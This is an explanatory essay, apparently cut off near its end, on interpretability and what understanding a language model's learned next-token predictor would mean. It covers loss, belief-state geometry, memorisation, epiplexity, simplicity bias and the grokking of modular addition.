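# What it would mean to understand the solution a language model learns for next-token prediction

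## What people know about a language model and what they do not

A large language model is a computer program that takes in a piece of text and returns a probability for everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People choose the program's layout, the text it learns from and the rule it learns by, but the learning process sets the billions of numbers in the program.

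*Do we understand how neural networks work?*, by SE Gyges, gives an example of what this leaves unexplained. Gyges asked Anthropic's model Claude for a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter. Claude wrote one that mentioned clover, and then gave reasons for mentioning it. Gyges can explain that Claude wrote a poem because someone asked for one, and that it had material to draw on because its training text contains poems, bees, and poems about bees. But neither Gyges nor anyone else can yet explain how the numbers inside the model produced those lines.

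### From text to numbers and back

The program first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives the example "un, believ, able". In *AI and humanity's long conversation*, the mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026) splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of which make up the word "echidna". The list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, is fixed before training starts.

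What happens next is easiest to follow in a model whose layout is public. Meta released one, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024. By 2026 it is an old model, but anyone can download it and count its parts. In *A Full Description of an LLM*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Nate Soares and his co-author walk through it roughly as follows:

- For each token, the program looks up a row of 16,384 numbers in a table.
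- The rows pass through 126 layers. In each layer an "attention" step mixes in numbers from earlier tokens, so that the row for "right" can come out differently after "turn" than after "the answer is". A second step, the feed-forward network, then transforms each row on its own.
- After the last layer, the program converts the final row into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one.
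- Ordinary human-written code picks a token, often with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the whole procedure again.

A poem comes out of this one token at a time.

The model's parameters are the numbers in the table and the layers. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed when someone uses the model. The activations are the numbers that the program computes from a particular text, so they differ from one text to another. A text of a thousand tokens has 16,384,000 activations at the first layer alone.

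Researchers use the word "feature" for a pattern of activations that appears to represent something. In the best-known case, which Gyges retells, Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude that was active when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they forced it to a high value, Claude brought up the bridge whether or not it made sense to. Changing an activation on purpose is called an intervention. It gives better evidence than observation does, because a pattern that merely accompanies talk of bridges would not be expected to cause it.

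### How training sets the parameters

Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts, which the field calls the loss. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and parameters $\theta$, the next-token loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token, averaged over all the tokens.

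Suppose the text so far is "Bees love", and the next two tokens are "clover" and a full stop. In this invented example, the model gives "clover" a probability of 1/4 and, after reading "clover", gives the full stop 1/2. With logarithms to base 2, the penalties are 2 bits and 1 bit, so the loss is 1.5 bits per token. If an adjustment to the parameters raises "clover" to 1/2 and leaves the full stop at 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit per token. If the model had given "clover" only 1/1024, the penalty for that token would have been 10 bits, because the penalty grows as the probability given to the actual next token shrinks.

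Gradient descent adjusts the parameters. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) writes the rule as $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \nabla L(\theta)$. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. The rule moves each parameter a small step in the opposite direction, where $\eta$ sets the step size, and the process repeats with more text. The paper also notes that engineers mostly use refinements of this rule in practice, but the idea is the same.

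Williamson illustrates the effect of repeated training steps with a small model trained on Shakespeare and prompted with "to be or not". After 200 steps, the model continues the prompt with random letters. After 1,000 steps, it produces English words and a speaker's name in capitals, as in a play script. By step 2,400, the output loosely passes for Shakespeare. Setting out names this way lowered the loss, so training gradually moved the parameters towards values that produced the format, without anyone specifying it.

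### The recipe and the solution

The last few paragraphs all describe parts of the training recipe: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. Gyges points out that people are guaranteed to understand the recipe, in the sense that somebody had to write it as code before training could start. It isn't mysterious, though it can be difficult and people spend careers improving it.

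The learned solution is the parameters that training produces and the computation they carry out. Gradient descent searches for parameter values that do well on the objective, but it produces no explanation of why they do well.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers with access to a model can read every parameter and record every activation, far more than any neuroscientist gets from a brain, and still be unable to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Gyges attributes the difficulty to scale. Each word of the bee poem depends on every word of the request, the poem's earlier words, a small random factor and the exact values of the parameters, which is too much for anyone to keep in mind at once. A computer can trace these dependencies, but a summary of the trace tends to be either uninformative or still too long to take in.

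*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) reports that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The token table alone has 128,256 rows of 16,384 parameters, or 2,101,346,304 in total. The row for "right" begins −0.00089, 0.01093, 0.00103. Someone reading one parameter a second, without sleep, would finish that row in about four and a half hours, the table in about 67 years and the whole model in about 12,800 years. They would still know almost nothing about what "right" does in the model, because the numbers have no labels and have an effect only in combination.

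People have also made some progress through mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to explain a trained network by finding the computations inside it. For example, researchers have traced some of the steps by which a model selects a rhyme. But this work covers little of what is inside a model. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. The second number is a guess, but Anthropic has no obvious reason to understate its own progress. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who thought it accurate in 2024 to say simply that we don't understand how neural networks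 work.

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) call this way of talking mystification, and partly a way to sell AI. They argue that we do know how these systems work because we designed and built them. We know their structure, what they are for, and what mathematical function we ask them to approximate. They add that all computational systems, including pendulums and databases, will behave in ways that nobody can predict or control, yet experts understand those systems well enough.

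All of that can be true without explaining the bee poem. Each item on their list is part of the recipe or follows from it. None of them distinguishes a network that has learned to write metrical verse from the same network before training, when its weights were random but its structure, purpose and target function were the same. So the disagreement seems to be less about the facts than about how much knowledge should count as understanding.

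### A job and a description

Gyges agrees that a language model is autocomplete, "one hundred percent", and that it is a bundle of statistics about words, but says this tells us as little about the model as knowing that rivers are water tells us about any given river. People often say that a model is only autocomplete to play down the whole question of what it has learned.

Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that next-token prediction is a model's job, and that naming the job doesn't explain how the model does it. He compares training to evolution, which shaped human beings for survival and reproduction. That doesn't mean a person solving an equation is thinking about reproduction, even indirectly. The person is doing mathematics, with a brain shaped by the pressure to reproduce. In the same way, the pressure to predict the next token shaped the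 model's parameters.

Alexander also supports the evolutionary comparison with a case from inside a model. Anthropic's researchers studied how Claude predicts where a line break will fall in text of fixed width. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. They found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far in the line as positions along a twisting curve in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by something like rotating one curve against another. Nobody could have inferred this from the objective, because "predict the next token" applies equally to a model that counts characters this way, one that counts them another way, and a poor one that guesses from the last word.

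Gyges makes the same point with sums. The training text contains strings like "73+37=110", and the objective rewards a high probability for the right answer. No network could memorise every possible sum, so it needs some way of adding. The best current account, according to Gyges, is that models place the numbers on a circle or helix and add by rotation. Yet a model that someone asks for its method will describe carrying the digits, as a schoolchild would. This bears on the bee poem too, because it means that Claude's stated reasons for the clover are weak evidence about what put the clover there. (Gyges thinks they are probably at least partly true.)

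These cases do not fully support Alexander's claim that, at a middle level of description, what happens inside a model looks like "good, normal thinking". The line-break result shows that the objective does not determine the mechanism, but finding a curve in six dimensions does little to settle whether that mechanism deserves to be called thinking.

The philosophers Downes, Forber and Grzankowski reach a similar conclusion in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) without looking inside a model. They observe that someone who wants to be very strict should refuse to say even that a model predicts tokens, and say only that it crunches numbers. Most people find that too strict, because the model's objective makes "predicts tokens" a correct and more informative description. But the philosophers see no good reason to stop at tokens once more informative descriptions are allowed on those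 grounds.

### From a predictor of any text to an assistant

Claude was trained further after next-token training on ordinary text. A model with only that first training will continue any text, but it does not treat a request as something to answer. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), prompted the untuned version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with "who was the president in 1880". It continued the sentence with invented history about a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it continued that text too, with a muddled tale about a Mrs. Taylor.

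Developers close this gap with post-training. The Llama Team ran several rounds of it on Llama 3. In each round they trained the model on examples of instructions with good responses, then used direct preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

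People disagree about whether "autocomplete" still describes the result. Piper thinks it does not, and that almost all the intelligent behaviour people see comes from the later training. A reader replied under her article that post-training only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that nearly all the information was already there. Gyges sides with the reader. After Philpax (2025) posted Gyges's essay to the forum Hacker News, a commenter objected that next-token prediction was only the first stage. Gyges answered that reinforcement learning also has a next-token objective, but the model wrote the tokens itself and someone selected them because they solved a problem.

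That exception is large, because autocomplete usually means guessing how existing text continues, and a model rewarded for correct answers is no longer trained to do only that. Piper's evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because her comparison mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of size. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and she herself calls it a very weak predictor. For the bee poem, the label matters less than either side might think. Post-training changes the same parameters that the first stage set, the finished model still produces one token at a time from a list of probabilities, and it still contains a learned solution that no person wrote.

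### Gyges's question

It is natural to assume that this solution is merely unexplained so far, and that enough work would explain it. Gyges doubts even that, and asks what the best solution to "be autocomplete" is, and what it would mean to understand it. The doubt rests on three claims:

- Training usually leads a network to the simplest solution within its reach.
- Some problems are so complex that even the simplest solution to them may be very complex.
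- If a solution is so complex that nobody can hold all its details in mind at once, there may be no such thing as understanding it.

Gyges states all of these claims cautiously ("tend to", "can be", "it isn't even clear"), and later uses the same reasoning to predict, more boldly, that the only correct explanation of a perfectly optimised system will be the whole system.

The claims need different kinds of support. Whether training favours simple solutions depends on what gradient descent does in practice, which experiments can help show. How complex the simplest good predictor of human writing must be is a question about human writing, and the answer doesn't depend on whether anyone has trained a network. The last claim depends on whether understanding something requires holding all its details in mind at once. People usually require less than that when they say they understand a car engine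 or a poem.

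## What the best possible next-token predictor would have to contain

How hard the best solution would be to understand depends partly on what it must contain. We can work out some of its contents from probability theory alone, without knowing what kind of machine makes the predictions.

### The lowest loss any predictor can reach

Suppose that when people write "Bees love", the next word is "clover" half the time, and "nectar" and "lavender" a quarter of the time each. Write $p$ for these (invented) true probabilities and $q$ for the probabilities that a model gives. The model's expected penalty on the next token is then a sum of two parts:

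$$-\sum_t p(t)\log q(t) \;=\; \underbrace{-\sum_t p(t)\log p(t)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}}_{\text{divergence } D(p\,\|\,q)}$$

The entropy depends only on the text, and here it is 1.5 bits. The divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree on every token and positive otherwise, so no model can have an expected penalty below 1.5 bits. A model that gives "clover" 1/4, "nectar" 1/4 and "lavender" 1/2 has an expected penalty of 1.75 bits, of which 0.25 bits is divergence.

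The best possible predictor therefore outputs the true probability of each token given everything that came before it. It is still often surprised. A model that was certain of "clover" would be right half the time, and its expected loss would be infinite, because the other half of the time it would have given the actual word a probability of zero. (Talk of "true probabilities" treats human writing as a random source, which is an idealisation, since most sentences get written only once.)

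A very small source can show what a predictor must contain to produce the right probabilities. Suppose that in a stream of 0s and 1s, 0 is always followed by 1, and 1 is followed by either symbol with equal chance. The ideal predictor needs two states, "the last symbol was 0" and "the last symbol was 1". In the long run a third of the symbols are 0s, since a 0 can only come after a 1 and does so half the time. The next symbol is certain after a 0 and has one bit of uncertainty after a 1, so the average uncertainty is $\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{2}{3}$ bit per symbol. A predictor with no memory can do no better than to give 1 a probability of 2/3 every time. Its average loss is about 0.92 bits per symbol, a quarter of a bit more than the ideal predictor's, because it lacks the two states.

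### Beliefs about a hidden state

In that stream the last symbol reveals the state of the source. Usually nothing does so directly. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats the cycle 0, 1, R, where R is a fair coin flip that comes out as 0 or 1. A predictor that starts reading in the middle doesn't know where in the cycle it is. The best it can do is to keep a probability for each position, which the field calls a belief state, and to update it by Bayes' rule whenever a symbol arrives:

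$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the list of probabilities before the new symbol $x$ arrives. The table $T^{(x)}$ gives, for each ordered pair of states, the chance that the source emits $x$ while moving from the first to the second. The denominator rescales the result so that it sums to one.

At the start, each position has probability 1/3. If the first symbol is 0, it was either the fixed 0, with weight 1/3, or a coin flip that came up 0, with weight 1/6. After rescaling, the predictor assigns probability 2/3 to the fixed 1 coming next and 1/3 to the fixed 0 coming next. If the next symbol is 1, it must be the fixed 1, so a coin flip follows.

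After either "01" or "10", the odds for the next symbol are even. After "01" the next symbol is the coin flip, and after "10" the 0 is equally likely to have been the fixed one or the coin. But if the next symbol is 0 in both cases, the one after it must be 0 following "010" and 1 following "100". A predictor that treated "01" and "10" alike because they give the same odds for the next symbol would predict worse one symbol later. So even a network trained only on the next token benefits from keeping information about the more distant future.

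The main experiment in that work used a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Each state favours one symbol but can emit the others, and the source tends to stay in its current state. No sequence of symbols ever reveals the current state with certainty, so new symbols keep leading to new beliefs, and the ideal predictor has infinitely many belief states. When these are plotted as points in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each hidden state, they form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

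### Looking for the beliefs in trained networks

Shai, Marzen and their co-authors trained a small transformer (the layered design with attention that Llama also uses) to predict Mess3 sequences. For every input sequence, they computed the ideal belief and recorded the 64 activations in the final layer. They then fitted a linear regression from the activations to the beliefs and found a plane in the activation space in which the points formed the predicted fractal.

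A regression with 64 inputs might produce a striking shape from any data, so the controls matter. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief went with which input, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

Linear regression also can't tell whether a network trained on Mess3 represents beliefs or next-symbol probabilities, because, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out, each is a linear function of the other. Any good predictor has to produce the probabilities anyway. The 2024 experiments avoid this problem by using another source, which emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both. Its ideal predictor has 36 belief states, many of which give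 the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 would be a perfect match) and poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (0.31). This pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers.

These results come from networks trained on sources with three to five states, and they show that the beliefs are present but not how the network computes them. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) explains much of that computation for Mess3. Bayes' rule updates a belief one symbol at a time, but attention handles all the earlier symbols in parallel. In these networks, attention adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol, and the corrections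 shrink exponentially with distance. The result is a fractal that differs from the one Bayes' rule produces, and the feed-forward step then bends it into approximately the right shape.

Balcells and his co-authors gave six full-size open language models 20,000 symbols each from 40 hidden sources. They had newly designed 30 of the sources, so those are unlikely to have been in the training data. A linear regression on the models' activations recovered the beliefs with peak scores between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that encoded the belief with an unrelated belief, the predictions got much worse, which suggests the models use that part. But even the unaltered models' predictions were some way from ideal. Within each family of sources, the 9-billion-parameter model they examined most closely was typically about as accurate as a predictor that uses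 only the last three to five symbols.

The evidence from ordinary prose is weaker. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write normal-looking text while nudging it towards one of eight unrelated features. The active feature moved step by step round a ring. A small model trained on this text scored 0.49 for how well it tracked the ideal beliefs about the hidden feature. A control model, trained on text in which the feature jumped about at random, scored 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the 0.49 probably comes from recognising the current feature rather than tracking how it moves. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched a 9-billion-parameter model for belief-like patterns that nobody had planted. Of 13 candidates, 5 passed at least one test of whether the whole pattern predicted the next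 token better than its best single feature. The most promising one seems to follow whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

### An infinite set with a short explanation

The ideal predictor for Mess3 has infinitely many belief states, more than anyone could hold in mind. But two numbers define the source, one for how strongly each state favours its own symbol and one for how readily the source changes state, and the update rule fits on one line. Someone who has the numbers and the rule can work out the correct belief after any sequence. The number of states a predictor can be in is therefore a poor guide to how long its explanation has to be. This is a problem for the quick version of Gyges's argument, which goes from "too many details to hold at once" to "perhaps nothing to understand".

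However, the explanation was short because the experimenters wrote the source, and nobody has written down the source of English. Jerpelea remarks that if we could model English with a handful of hidden Markov models (the family to which Mess3 belongs), we wouldn't need language models. Shai, Marzen and their co-authors expect that a full belief state for natural language would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so the network would have to compress it.

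A predictor can compress its beliefs by representing separate matters separately. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained networks on five independent hidden processes whose outputs were merged into a single token. A belief about every combination of states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$ dimensions, while five separate beliefs need two each, or 10 in all. The trained networks used about 10. Early in training, they tended towards separate beliefs even when the processes were not quite independent and separating them reduced accuracy. The experiment did not involve text, but if something similar happens there, a model might represent a poem's metre and subject more or less separately, which would make both easier to find.

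### Facts that no rule supplies

A source with two parameters also contains very little to learn, whereas human writing is full of particular facts. After "The Battle of Hastings took place in", a good predictor gives a high probability to 1066, a date that can't be derived from grammar or arithmetic. The ideal predictor has all such facts by definition, but a learner has to get them from its training data, where many appear only once or twice.

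Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that a learner in this position has to memorise rare cases to come close to the best possible accuracy. He studies classification, where a learner sees $n$ labelled examples and has to label new ones. The examples come from many kinds of thing, such as species of bird photographed from different angles, and most kinds are rare. If a kind appears exactly once and its true frequency is around $1/n$, it will probably come up again, so remembering its label helps. If it is far rarer than that, remembering the label is nearly useless. The learner can't tell from a single example which case it is, so it has to memorise both sorts to avoid missing the useful ones.

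He also estimates the size of the loss. If 50,000 examples are drawn from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the $i$-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to $1/i$, about 17% of the examples will be the only one of their kind. A learner that doesn't fit such examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common labels.

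"Memorise" has an exact meaning here. For a learning algorithm $A$ and a dataset $S$, the degree to which $A$ memorises the label $y_i$ of example $x_i$ is

$$\Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S \setminus i)}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

An example's memorisation score is the chance that the trained model gets the example right, minus the chance that it would have got it right if that example had been missing from the data. A label that the model could have predicted from the other examples doesn't count as memorised.

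The proof concerns labels, not next tokens, and it assumes that the rest of the data gives little help with many examples. That seems true of dates and names but not of spelling and grammar. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that it is unclear how far theorems of this kind apply to typical datasets. Still, it is hard to see how a predictor could give 1066 a high probability without storing the date in some form.

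Two studies have estimated how much information a language model can store. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models on biographies of made-up people, so that the amount of information in the text was known exactly, and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) used random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them, and found about 3.6 bits per parameter. At the lower rate, the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, could hold about 100 gigabytes. Both studies used much smaller models, and they measured how much a model can hold, which may be more than a good predictor needs.

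For comparison, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated that a person who learns a language stores about 1.5 megabytes of information about it. They added up the bits needed for speech sounds, syntax, and the forms, meanings and frequencies of words. Word meanings made up nearly all of the total, and syntax took less than a thousand bits. The estimate is rough and leaves out everything a person knows about the world. But the gap is a factor of more than 60,000, which leaves a lot of room for things other than knowledge of the language.

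### Structure that a limited learner can extract

A count of stored bits treats a useful rule and a random telephone number alike. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a way to separate the structure in data from the noise. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to the data and finish within a time limit $T$. For each program $P$, add its own length in bits, $|P|$, to the expected number of bits needed to encode the data $X$ with its help. Then choose the program with the smallest total:

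$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big] \Big\}$$

The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity, and the remaining bits are the data's time-bounded entropy. Random noise has high entropy and almost no epiplexity, because the best program assigns every symbol the same probability. An endless 010101 has little of either. Data has high epiplexity only if lengthening the program keeps saving more bits in encoding the data than it adds to the program.

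Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training networks. The simplest method adds up how far the loss lies above its final value at each step of training. A network whose loss keeps falling for a long time has taken in more than one whose loss drops at once or never drops. This estimate tends to be several times higher than a more rigorous one, so it is better for ranking datasets than for measuring them. With the rigorous method, web text had more epiplexity than records of chess games, which had more than small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail. *PRECOCIAL* (2026), which applied the simple method to artificial training data, found it better at telling broad types of data apart than at ranking similar datasets.

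The simplest solution depends on the time limit. Finzi and his co-authors trained networks to predict the state of a row of cells after many applications of a short rule. A network with enough computation to apply the rule step by step needs only a short program. Networks with less computation did better by predicting the result directly, probably by learning the shapes that travel along the row and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program. In principle, a short program might even predict human writing by simulating the physics of the people who write it, but no computer could run it. So even if the world has simple laws, Gyges's second claim, that the simplest solution may be very complex, can hold for every predictor anyone could build.

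A predictor may also need methods that the writer never used. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the example of a murder mystery. The author can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the name has to reason from the clues. The researchers tested a simple version with eight symbols and a table of the probabilities that each symbol follows another. The program that wrote the training data printed part of the table, then used the whole table to generate a sequence, which only required looking numbers up. To predict the sequence well, a network had to use the printed numbers and estimate the missing ones from the sequence so far. The networks learned to do both, and measured epiplexity was higher when part of the table was missing than when all or none of it was.

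### What rhyme adds

In rhyming verse, the next word can depend on pronunciation, which the text doesn't record. Suppose one line of a couplet ends in "day" and the next so far reads "and slept among the new-mown". A predictor that has learned about farms but not about sounds might give eight nouns, including "hay", a probability of 1/8 each, so its loss would be 3 bits if the next word is "hay". One that recognises the couplet and has learned which words rhyme with "day" could give "hay" a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Spelling would help here, but it is unreliable, since "weigh" and "bouquet" also rhyme with "day", while "cough" and "though" don't rhyme with each other. The ideal predictor therefore needs some equivalent of a pronouncing dictionary, although its input contains no sound.

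A list of pronunciations is worth its space if it saves more bits on the training data than it takes to describe, which is the kind of calculation that defines epiplexity. If one token in a million is a rhyme like this one, Llama 3's 15.6 trillion training tokens contain 15.6 million of them, and saving 2 bits on each comes to about 31 million bits. A list of 50,000 pronunciations at 50 bits each takes up 2.5 million bits. On these invented figures, the shortest total description includes the list. But the list lowers the average loss by only two millionths of a bit per token, and training may never find so small a gain.

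The rhyme also matters before the end of the line. If the first line had ended in "night" instead of "day", the first word of the second line might be just as likely to be "and". The two histories would then lead to the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the last word of the line, much as "01" and "10" did in the coin-flip cycle. An ideal predictor has to distinguish them throughout the line. It could do this with probabilities over the possible endings, without picking a rhyme in advance.

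Metre also affects which words are likely to come next. In ordinary prose about bees, "nectar" and "lavender" were equally likely. In the trochaic verse that Gyges asked for, where stressed and unstressed syllables alternate, "clover" and "nectar" fit easily, but "lavender" is awkward because it has two weak syllables in a row. The best predictor would shift probability from "lavender" to words that fit the metre, so it would have to contain information about where the stress falls in each word.

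## Whether training finds the simplest solution

Gyges's argument starts from the claim that training usually leads a network to the simplest solution within its reach. Testing the claim requires a definition of "simplest", and researchers use at least three:

- The simplest solution is the one with the shortest program. DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, give the standard definition, $K(s) = \min_p \{\mathrm{len}(p) : \mathrm{exec}(p) = s\}$, which is the length of the shortest program $p$ that prints the string $s$. A million 1s have a very short program. A million coin flips almost certainly don't, because the program has to contain the flips. This length is called the Kolmogorov complexity.
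- The simplest solution is the one whose parameters take the fewest bits to write down.
- The simplest solution is the one that a network computes most often when someone sets its parameters at random.

Program length and frequency under random parameters are properties of a function, meaning the complete list of a network's answers to all possible inputs. The description length of the parameters is a property of a particular network, so two networks that compute the same function can differ in how much their parameters can be compressed.

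No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given string, so researchers compress the string and treat the size of the compressed file as an upper limit on the program's length.

### Random networks and simple functions

Much of the evidence that networks favour simple functions comes from networks so small that researchers can count the functions they produce. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) uses a network with seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1. The inputs have $2^7 = 128$ possible combinations, so a function can be written as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each combination. There are $2^{128}$ such functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, and the network can express almost all of them.

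They set the parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up. If every function were equally likely, they would have had practically no chance of seeing any of them twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again. All the common ones had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to the method that zip files use, which is low when a list repeats itself. The results fit a bound from information theory:

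$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random parameters produce the function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ is its estimated complexity, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the network but not on $f$. If $a = 1$, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on $P(f)$.

Many parameter settings produce the simplest function, which always answers 0, because it only requires the final score to stay below the threshold, whatever the rest of the network does. An irregular list of outputs needs many parameters to have the right values together. The London Institute's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (2026), a summary of a talk by its director, Thomas Fink, announces a proof that depth alone leads to this kind of exponential decay in one exactly solvable layered model.

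Networks are trained before they are used, so it matters whether the bias survives training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, trained similar networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Exactly $2^{64}$ functions fit the training inputs perfectly, and picking one of them at random would do no better than guessing on the test inputs. The trained networks did much better than guessing when the target function was simple.

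To check that the bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it in one type of network by drawing the initial parameters from a wider range. The network with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on simple targets. Both versions did badly on very complex targets.

Even the weakened network was strongly biased. The researchers estimate that it was about $10^{25}$ times as likely to produce one of the simplest functions as an average one. This was not enough, because the number of functions with complexity $K$ grows as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, the total probability of all functions with complexity $K$ is proportional to

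$$2^K \cdot 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}$$

When $\alpha = 1$, the two effects cancel, and a random network's function is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. The network with the stronger bias roughly matched this case. When $\alpha = 0.8$, the functions of complexity 100 are together about a thousand times as likely as those of complexity 50.

So the result is weaker than "networks find the simplest solution". The bias keeps complex functions from crowding out simple ones, and much of the selection among functions then comes from the training data. A thousand training runs from different random starts ended at many different functions. In the more strongly biased network, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, so it must have given wrong outputs for some of the test inputs.

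The link between random parameters and training is also approximate. Mingard and colleagues rely on earlier work that found gradient descent arrives at each function about as often as random sampling would if one kept only the networks that fit the training data. They saw similar patterns on two small image datasets, but they tested only networks that assign labels, not language models. They think much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4 probably comes from other biases, which the training algorithm introduces. They also point out that no bias helps on average over all possible targets. A preference for simplicity is useful because the data people care about has structure.

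### A network that adds on a clock face

These experiments measure how simple a function is without showing how a network computes it. Researchers have studied the computation most closely for modular addition, in which numbers start again from 0 after reaching a fixed limit, like the hours on a clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but still did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it got nearly all the unseen sums right too. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

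By examining the parameters and activations, they worked out what the trained network does:

1. It turns $a$ and $b$ into the angles $wa$ and $wb$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$, and represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It adds the angles with the identity $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$ and the matching one for the sine.
3. For each possible answer $c$, it computes $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, and it picks the $c$ for which this is largest. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when $c$ is the right answer.

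On a 12-hour clock with $k = 1$, $w$ is 30 degrees. Adding 9 and 5 starts with their angles, 270 and 150 degrees. The cosines are 0 and −0.87, and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and its sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. That is an angle of 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, gets −1.

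With 113 numbers on the dial and $k = 1$, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's score of 1. The network avoids this by using five values of $k$ (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adding up the scores. At $k = 41$, for example, the neighbours score only −0.65. Answers 11 away from the right one score 0.998 at $k = 41$, but they do worse at the other values of $k$. If all five values count equally, the total is 5 for the right answer, about −2 for its neighbours, and about 1.3 for the answers 11 away.

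The evidence for this account is unusually good. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Replacing the real scores with that weighted sum lowered the loss on addition problems not seen in training. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to no better than chance.

### The same sums by another method

Zhong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that different training settings can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for modular addition. They call the method above the Clock and the other one the Pizza.

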